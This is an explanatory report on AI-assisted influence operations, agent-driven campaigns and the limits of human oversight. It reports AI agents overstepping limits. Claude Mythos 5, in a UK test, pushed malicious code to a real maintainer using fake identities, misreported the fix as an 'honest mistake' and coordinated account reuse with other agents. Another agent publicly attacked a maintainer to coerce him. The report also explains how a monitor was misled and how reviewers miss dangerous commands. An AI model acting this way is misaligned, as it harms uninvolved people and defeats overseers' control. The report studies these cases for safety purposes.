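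This agent also impersonated a real activist on Telegram. It read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, with their political views and arrest histories, to tailor its messages to them.

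The same network had the most formal human review of the four. Correctors checked the content and passed it to managers, and a committee had to approve it. Anthropic does not say whether the committee saw the replies in live conversations before the agent sent them. Because chats move quickly, it seems more likely that the committee approved articles and videos, while the agent replied to contacts within its standing instructions. Either way, the review protected the organisation's message, not the people the organisation was deceiving.

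The commercial network relied more on large-scale repetition than on conversation. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with its own X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on X. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real ones with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

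Anthropic could not identify the customers, but it concluded that the network's politics changed according to who was paying. If so, the customers set the aim. The agency set up the sites and a standard format for the articles, and the model wrote thousands of articles in that format.

Three Iranian state institutions used Claude mainly for planning: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a propaganda office in the city of Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Their staff had Claude draft campaign plans, manuals, invented personas and databases of targets. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. One set of documents covered arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

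People remained heavily involved in distribution. The Mashhad office used dozens of activists to repackage material and paid to promote it on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Claude's role in planning was also limited. A model that drafts a plan on request saves officials a lot of work, but they still decide which plan to ask for and whether to carry it out.

The table below puts these four operations beside IntelEye's experiment and the Iranian network aimed at Americans.

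| Operation | Aim | Plan | Writing | Publishing | Measuring | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | The same person | Claude | Scheduled software | Unknown | Unknown |
| NCRI-aligned network | People, probably its leadership | People, with the agent's help | The agent, with human correctors | The agent in chats, an automated system on Instagram | Unknown | People updated the agent's instructions |
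| 70-site network | The agency, probably for clients | The agency | Claude | Automated system | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iranian institutions | Officials | Officials, using Claude's drafts | Claude and activists | Activists and paid channels | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans | State-backed group | Unknown | Agents (US officials) or partly AI (Meta) | Agents (US officials) or operators (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown |
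| IntelEye | The company | The company, though the model chose topics | Agents | Agents | Unknown | Unknown |

US officials may have meant "every stage" to include the unknowns in the fifth row, but the examples in the press do not cover them.

Another of Anthropic's nine cases, a commercial platform aimed at elections in Malaysia, gives a rare view of how an operation measures its results. Its operators used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views, but the platform's own fake accounts, about a thousand in all, generated those likes and views. Users could even set how many artificial views each target should receive. An agent that revised its messages to raise these numbers would be adapting them to the platform's fake accounts rather than to real people.

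The same report describes hacking operations in which agents did more by themselves. Some worked against several victims at once for hours or days with very little supervision, although people still tended to choose the targets and review the results. Part of the reason may be that a hacking agent finds out almost immediately whether a stolen password works, while an agent in an influence operation may never find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

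### How far the operations reached

Anthropic rated the reach of these operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories represent wider distribution and greater public exposure.

| Category | Operation | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan posts praising a minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
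| Two | 70-site network | Its own websites and X accounts |
| Two | NCRI-aligned network | The council's own media and supporting accounts |
| Two | Malaysian election platform | Several platforms, with no sign of spread to real communities |
| Three | Bangladeshi fake news | Several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Three | Iranian institutions | Sympathetic channels on the Iranian app Eitaa and other platforms |
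| Three | Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Several social media platforms |
| Four | Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM radio, Telegram channels and local news outlets |

None of the operations reached Category Five or Six. Anthropic did not rate its ninth case, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor. Anthropic matched some of the texts to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and another text that was broadcast.

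The scale describes where content travelled, not how many people saw or believed it. The Bangladeshi videos reached Category Three because they appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had an audience beyond those channels. A post that reached far more people on a single platform might get a lower rating.

Meta's follower counts give a better idea of audience size, though a follower may never read a post or agree with it. The Iranian network had 79,400 followers, which is unusually many. Even so, according to Proto Thema, Meta told Axios that the network's reach was moderate and its engagement "meaningful but limited". None of the operators' approaches to public figures and media outlets led to a collaboration.

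A Russian network in the same report did much worse, despite some of the most elaborate use of AI. It invented a think tank and fictitious analysts with matching photos, videos and research papers. The network spent about $6,400 on adverts and ended with roughly 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. That is about $16 per follower, compared with the $6.14 that Liapakis's agent paid for each newsletter lead. Some of the adverts, however, may have been meant to spread a message rather than win followers.

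Most fake accounts get almost no response. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of Russian and Chinese accounts over three years by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, found that the typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. But it also found an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, so the typical rate can obscure the few accounts with large followings.

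### Why distribution was harder than writing

The 70-site network had thousands of articles and hardly any readers. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before it could build a real audience. But the sites were publishing by September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least about three months to build one. A new site starts without readers, and having a model write another hundred articles does not solve that problem. The AI Village fundraisers had the same problem in 2026, when they produced far more material than their small following could use.

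Platforms also remove accounts for reasons that have little to do with the writing. Meta's systems detect accounts by their behaviour and their connections to each other, so a more convincing post does not necessarily prevent an account's removal. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, has relied on volume since late 2024, but Meta says it usually blocks the campaign's adverts before anyone sees them. Cheaper writing would help Doppelganger produce more adverts, but Meta would probably block most of those too.

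The operations with the widest real reach already had an outlet. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded in 2017. The station already had a frequency and regular listeners when the operator started using Claude to write for it. Anthropic found the same pattern with Russian state broadcasters.

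However, distribution can also be automated. The Israeli commercial network used AI-written comments to promote its main accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram, although it spent only about $100 on adverts. Meta does not say how many of those followers were real people. The network had clusters of fake accounts and could have supplied some of the followers itself, so the figure may exaggerate what the comments achieved.

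The security company Recorded Future is more confident about AI's effect. In *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, it concludes that AI almost certainly sped up Iran's propaganda and extended the reach of its information campaigns. This is compatible with Anthropic's cases if AI helped organisations that already had channels that needed content. Recorded Future attributes Iran's strength more to its established methods than to its AI. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, the researcher DiResta (2026) also accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

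An operation can do harm even when it reaches few people. The NCRI-aligned network sent an invented breaking news story to just over 30 of the activist's contacts. But the message came from an account that appeared to belong to someone they knew, and some of the network's targets lived in a country where contact with the opposition can be dangerous. The Breakout Scale was not designed to measure that kind of harm, and a campaign's follower count does not show whether it could cause catastrophic harm.

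### What developers and platforms can see

Each kind of investigator sees a different part of an operation. Anthropic can see people plan campaigns and write messages with Claude, but not what happens to the material after they publish it. Meta sees accounts, posts and connections on its own services, but usually has no record of what someone asked a model to do. Its follower counts also leave out audiences on TikTok, X and Telegram. These differences alone could explain why one report on an operation emphasises planning and another fake accounts.

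Both companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel rather than typical misuse, so they probably make the average operation look more sophisticated than it is. The most careful operators may never be detected, which biases the reports in the other direction. Early detection also lowers the measured reach. If a developer bans an operator before they publish anything, the campaign will seem to have failed to attract an audience, even though it never had the chance to reach one.

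The reports also depend on each other. Meta found the fake think tank after OpenAI shared information, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. This sharing helps companies catch more operations, but it means that the same network can appear in several reports. Meta, Axios and The New York Times have all reported on the Iranian network, and a reader who saw each story separately might count three Iranian campaigns.

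The published cases also lag behind the technology. Anthropic's influence cases ended by August 2026, and none involved its more capable models, Claude Fable or Mythos. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told The New York Times that campaigns led by agents will probably become more common, partly because agents can pass for human users.

The largest gap concerns downloadable models. OpenAI and Anthropic can ban someone who misuses ChatGPT or Claude and study their requests afterwards. Ynet points out that nobody can withdraw a model that is already running on private computers. The model's developer also receives no record of what it does there. US officials say that the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns all used downloadable models. Agents reportedly did the most in these campaigns, which are therefore the ones AI developers are least able to examine.

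## How could a campaign loop without people lead to catastrophic harm?

An unsupervised campaign loop could contribute to a catastrophe in at least three ways. A small group could run a mass campaign without staff who might refuse or leak. A lawful business could let an agent pursue a proxy metric at such a scale that nobody notices whom it hurts. An agent could also start deceiving and pressuring people without being asked to. Agents have already pressured individual software developers unprompted, so far without success.

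OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a small group seizes control of a country, the harm is comparably severe even if nobody dies at first, because the people who live there may have no way to reverse it.

### A mass campaign without staff

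Anyone who wants to seize power needs helpers, and helpers can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check, which has restrained leaders throughout history. Persuasion is only one of the capabilities that concern them, but the same reasoning applies to propaganda.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed hundreds of people to post under false identities. In 2015 one of them, Lyudmila Savchuk, gave its internal documents to journalists. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of exposing the operation in a given year, independently of the others. An operation with 400 employees would then have about a 2% chance of getting through the year without a leak, compared with 95% for one run by five people and a set of agents.

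Even after a leak alerts the public, someone still has to act on the warning. Savchuk's disclosures did not close the agency, which went on to run fake American accounts during the 2016 presidential election.

Several other things would have to go right for the group.

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a capable model | No developer can see the requests or cut off access | People can already download capable models, though the best of these trail the leading ones |
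| Replace the staff | Agents can plan, write, publish and respond for months | Agents have done this in simulations, but people planned most known operations |
| Reach a large audience | Accounts survive and people pay attention | Most known operations reached few people |
| Change what people do at a decisive moment | Messages affect votes, protests or obedience | Experiments show effects on attitudes, petitions and donations, mostly in paid studies |
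| Turn this into power | Courts, police and the army comply or stand aside | A campaign cannot achieve this alone |

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a campaign may not need to win many arguments to cause harm. Thousands of coordinated agents could join existing communities and make a fringe opinion look popular, and people who take their cues from those around them might then adopt it or keep quiet about disagreeing. The same agents could harass journalists and candidates until some of them withdraw from public life. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but it includes harms that a survey measuring changes in opinion would miss.

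A model can also refuse, as an employee can. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly argued against the false vaccine claim it was supposed to promote. A developer that rents out its model can witness what a campaign is doing, as Savchuk did. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer can't see how it is used, and the new owner can train it to refuse less. Davidson and colleagues worry most about people inside an AI company or a government, who could have access to better models than anyone else and might secretly make them loyal to a few individuals. In that case, the small group could be the developer's own leaders.

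### A lawful campaign that nobody reviews

A campaign can cause harm without anyone intending it. Imagine a company that sells food supplements and tells its agent to increase sales. After months of testing, the agent finds that emails about the side effects of a common heart medicine sell the most supplements. Every statement in the emails is true, and they never tell anyone to stop taking the medicine.

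Suppose 20 million people who take the medicine read these emails, one in 1,000 of them stops taking it, and one in 50 of those who stop dies as a result. Then 20,000 people would stop and 400 would die. The company's figures show only the sales. A doctor with 500 such patients would see, on average, 0.5 patients who stopped.

Four hundred deaths would be a scandal, but they would fall short of OpenAI's threshold. To reach it, the message would need a much larger audience, or many sellers' agents would have to discover it separately. The second possibility is plausible because many businesses use the same few models and would learn from similar customers. An epidemic would also increase the harm, since people who avoid a vaccine can infect others.

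The example assumes that the emails stay within the law, that the metric leaves out the harm, and that the owner looks only at the metric. The last two were true of the newsletter trial for about two weeks, when Liapakis's agent counted cleaning companies as successes and nobody looked at the sign-ups. A model's stated principles may do little to prevent the harm. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

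Tobacco advertising is the best reason to take this route seriously. Cigarette companies advertised lawfully for decades while smoking killed millions of people. People wrote and approved those adverts, so tobacco is also a reason not to expect too much from human review. An agent could find a profitable and harmful message faster than people did, and there might be no employee to feel uneasy about it.

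### An agent that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026 an agent ran a small campaign that nobody had asked for, aimed largely at one person. The agent was Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

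Claude Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then decided that the simulated network got some of its software from a public project. The project's maintainer was a real developer with no connection to the exercise. The agent submitted a malicious change to the project, researched the people who ran the project, and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change.

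An outside developer warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it, while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent kept trying until it reached the run's text limit.

These steps form a small campaign loop. AISI set only the technical goal, and the agent added the aim of winning over a stranger.

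AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

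One agent also left public messages in which it offered to work with other agents on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts. Nobody had designed this cooperation, and it would matter a great deal if there were thousands of agents instead of a few dozen.

The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the agent attempted the forbidden route. But this fault can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with sound instructions.

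According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the safeguards that the company applies to its general-release models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. During the incident, the defence was people's caution. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

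### Did the model think the maintainer was imaginary?

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

During long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's history into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether going ahead would harm anyone.

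After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence about the victim, which is useful to know when writing operating limits. But a rule that fails 12% of the time is a poor defence against serious harm. The rule was in the summary. An operator would normally put it in the agent's original instructions, where it might have had more effect.

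Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every kind that the models used favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred from signs of AI coding tools in the project that its maintainer was an AI, though many human developers use such tools. It made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

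Anthropic had reached a similar view in September after studying four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. In July the company had said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. In the most serious of these cases, which also involved Mythos 5, separate copies of the model that looked at individual pieces of evidence without the task's history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

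The same bias can make supervision fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed this September case because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. This suggests checking what a campaign agent sends and to whom, without relying on the agent's explanation.

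### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replay on seven models. All except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Anthropic's own replay, as Kumari reports it, gave more favourable results for some models. From one point in the transcript, three models began the attack in 0–13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

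The starting point may explain much of the difference. AISI's replay began when the malicious change was ready to submit, so every model started with a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of Anthropic's findings, models that recognised the harm early attacked less, but they almost never stopped once they had begun, which fits this explanation. If so, a checkpoint before an agent first contacts someone would be more useful than one halfway through.

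AISI also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises, where they had to form any plan against an outsider themselves.

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
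| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might find an attack that works.

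Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but the cause is disputed. Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, and its September assessment found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested for alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse with a real maintainer.

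GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, but the attack still broke its instructions.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In a different simulation for its September assessment, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, the two newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. One exercise in Anthropic's set had no solution within the permitted limits, which may have put more pressure on the models. A charity can't use either figure to estimate how often its fundraising agent would deceive a donor.

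All these tests involved asking a model to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the company also said the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". The spam and false invoices from Bottleneck Labs' agents support that concern, since the agents had only been told to make money.

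### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him. Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, but he did not reverse it.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer. Its operator later came forward anonymously. By Shambaugh's account, the operator denied telling the agent to write the attack and had not read it before publication. But the operator had given the agent a personality through written instructions to have strong opinions and not back down when it was right. The operator had also set it up to look for projects, contribute code and write a blog with little supervision.

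If this account is accurate, a person chose the general aim and the agent's personality, and the agent chose the victim and the method. It is hard to check, because the operator is anonymous and had an obvious reason to play down their part. A few aggressive instructions can make a hostile act much more likely without ordering it, so acting "on its own initiative" is a matter of degree. The AISI case is stronger evidence that an agent can act on its own initiative, because the institute had complete records and had not given the agent an aggressive personality.

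### How pressure on one person could become a catastrophe

Neither maintainer gave in. The damage if they had is hard to estimate, but a case from 2024 gives some idea. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the overworked volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a small program found in many Linux systems. Other accounts, apparently fake, complained about slow progress and pushed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and added a hidden way into computers that used the program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems.

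As far as anyone knows, people carried out that operation. It shows that patiently pressuring one volunteer can come close to compromising many of the world's servers. Mythos 5 used similar social methods, but did so hastily and was easy to spot.

To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to succeed where Mythos 5 failed, against someone whose decision affects many others, such as an engineer at a water company or an official deciding whether to trust a warning. The harm would also have to spread before anyone stopped the agent or repaired the damage. More agents would make a catastrophe more likely, even if each one rarely misbehaves. If one agent in 100,000 tried something similar in a year, ten million agents would make 100 attempts.

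### Small effects, scarce attention and platform defences

The evidence against a catastrophe is strongest for mass political campaigns, because most known operations reached few people and the clearest effects on attitudes come from paid studies.

DiResta opens her October 2026 assessment with examples of people using AI to produce material, including a former editor-in-chief of Russia's Sputnik Moldova who used Claude to churn out articles. She treats the effect on public opinion as a separate question. This makes sense because almost all the documented gains from AI are in the amount and quality of material, while a coup or a stolen election would depend on what people did after seeing it.

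A small average effect can decide a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. A campaign that reached 1% of those voters and persuaded 1% of the people it reached to change sides would have changed the margin by about 1,200 votes. But few elections are that close, other campaigns push in the opposite direction, and the winner still has to govern under the same courts and laws.

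These objections apply less to a lawful business, which can buy attention and already has its customers' addresses. They hardly apply to an agent that writes to one maintainer. Maintainers read messages about their projects as part of their work, so scarce attention offers much less protection.

Platform defences help in these smaller cases. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 sometimes abandoned an attack because it could not open the accounts it needed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such obstacles may prevent fewer attacks as models become more capable. Sign-up checks also don't stop an agent that uses its operator's own account, as the charity's agent would.

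### How developers and the EU classify manipulation

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs with the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which the company must consider extra protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale.

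OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet the new criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company chose to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

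The last of OpenAI's criteria fits a biological weapon better than a campaign, because a company can usually correct a false advert and a country can hold another election. But even though the supplement emails would do their damage slowly, a correction would come too late for people who had already died. A government that took power through deception might not allow another election.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy left out persuasion for a different reason. The company considered the risk important but did not think anyone understood it well enough to support firm commitments. Anthropic instead bans influence operations in its usage rules and looks for customers who break those rules. This is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it leaves the company without an agreed point at which a model becomes too persuasive to release under ordinary safeguards.

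The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code mentions possible damage to democracy and fundamental rights, so a manipulation risk can fall under the code without involving a large number of deaths. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to assess a risk that their own frameworks left out at the time.

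These approaches to manipulation mostly address the risk that a person will misuse a persuasive model. Mythos 5's pressure on the maintainer fits better under loss of control, or under the companies' separate work on misaligned models. A developer could therefore measure how well a model persuades paid volunteers without learning whether it would invent several people to achieve its goal.

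## How much do human reviewers catch?

People catch very little when they have to approve a long series of routine actions. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. There seems to be no comparable experiment on agent-written messages, so reviewers of campaign messages might do better or worse. Some of the worst problems in a campaign also can't be detected by reading any single message, however carefully.

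### What a reviewer needs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, define oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. To reduce those risks in a campaign, a reviewer needs information, skill, time, authority and a motive to say no.

Suppose the charity's agent drafts an email claiming that £2 buys a malaria net. The fundraiser can stop it only if she can see what the supplier charges and knows that delivery costs belong in the figure. She also needs more than a few seconds to check, the power to hold the email, and a manager who won't blame her if donations fall short that month. If any of these is missing, she will probably approve the email.

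Whether reviewers object to deception depends partly on their motives, which are easy to overlook. The approval committee in the network aligned with the National Council of Resistance of Iran could have reviewed every word and still had no reason to object to the deception.

Finding reviewers with all the necessary skills is also hard. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically give the job either to subject experts or to people trained to detect AI failures. A fundraiser knows what donors complain about but may not suspect that a model has invented a plausible price for a net, while someone trained in AI failures would suspect it but might not know the real price.

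*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists reasons people miss problems, including badly designed screens and too little time, attention, motivation or training. If the charity's approval screen shows only the email's text, the fundraiser usually won't look up the price herself.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to pick out a few bad outputs among many good ones. A hit is a bad message the reviewer stops, a miss is a bad message she lets through, and a false alarm is a good message she stops by mistake.

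Suppose the charity's agent writes 2,000 messages a day and 1% of them are bad. A reviewer who reads them all, catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones will stop 14 bad messages and 99 good ones, and let 6 bad ones through. Only about one in eight of the messages she stops is bad, so her colleagues may well start to see her as an obstacle and press her to approve more.

Signal detection theory separates how well she can tell good messages from bad ones (her sensitivity) from how suspicious she has to be before she says no (her threshold). The usual measure of sensitivity is:

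d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. With H = 0.70 and F = 0.05, her sensitivity, d′, is about 2.2. If she gives in to the pressure and cuts her false alarm rate to 1% while d′ stays the same, her hit rate falls to about 44%. She then wrongly stops 20 good messages, but she lets through 11 of the 20 bad ones instead of 6.

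Telling a reviewer to be stricter changes only her threshold, so she will stop more bad messages and more good ones. Showing her the supplier's price next to the claim could raise her sensitivity, letting her stop more bad messages without stopping more good ones.

An approval rate doesn't measure what share of bad messages a reviewer catches. If a fundraiser reviewing an agent's messages approves 99% of 2,000, the 20 she stopped could be all of the bad ones or none of them. To find out, someone has to plant messages they know are bad and count how many she stops.

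### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, was central to criticism of human oversight well before agents could run campaigns. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can then make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems without fixing them.

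Later work has mostly supported the first part of this argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the person lacks control over the system or the organisation has set up the oversight badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes. It also reports that attempts to help reviewers, such as training them or showing them the system's confidence level, have had inconsistent results.

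The same paper cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, so the criticism does not apply everywhere. People have also corrected several of the agents described so far. An Anthropic employee knew about the law against onion contracts, and an AI Village organiser knew the previous year's true fundraising total. Both knew something the agents didn't, and neither was working through a queue of approvals. These examples may be unrepresentative, though, because routine approvals that work are less likely to be reported.

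Review can also weaken the skills it requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that people who make the final decision in an automated system can lose their awareness of the situation and their expertise. The charity's fundraiser may spend a year approving the agent's emails without writing one herself or speaking to a donor who felt misled.

### One dangerous command in each session

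Anthropic's experiment measured this problem. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before it ran a command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test concerned their approvals.

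Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a feature that automatically reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The testers would have added little to the checker. They stopped only six commands that it allowed, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. People and software apparently tended to miss the same commands, so adding a human reviewer may help less than you would expect from their separate hit rates.

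The testers were probably less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, though knowing that they were in a study may have made them more careful. The dangerous commands were rare, which was realistic, since most messages in an ordinary campaign are harmless. Research on tasks such as baggage screening has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

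Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gives no false alarm rates for the experiment, in which a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

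Commands also differ from campaign messages. A programmer can often see from a command alone that it would delete a database, but nobody can tell whether "£2 buys a net" is true just by reading it. But a fundraiser probably finds emails easier to read than most people find commands, and may care more about what goes out under the charity's name.

Automatic checkers are better suited to some campaign errors than others. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after Claude's attempt to upload it to an internal drive failed. Software can detect that a destination is public, but it would have more trouble detecting that a true story about one family gives a misleading picture of what the charity does.

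### How people use approval gates

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, gives a figure of 93%, which may cover a different period or set of users. Most commands are safe, so these high approval rates don't prove that people are careless, but the experiment makes them worrying.

People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely because plans arrive less often and explain what the agent is trying to do. Plans also contain more to disagree with. Some rejections must be matters of taste, and Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans contained a serious mistake.

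Many users have also removed the approval step, at least in part. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without a permission prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. The same could happen at a charity if a busy fundraiser clicked "don't ask again" and forgot about it.

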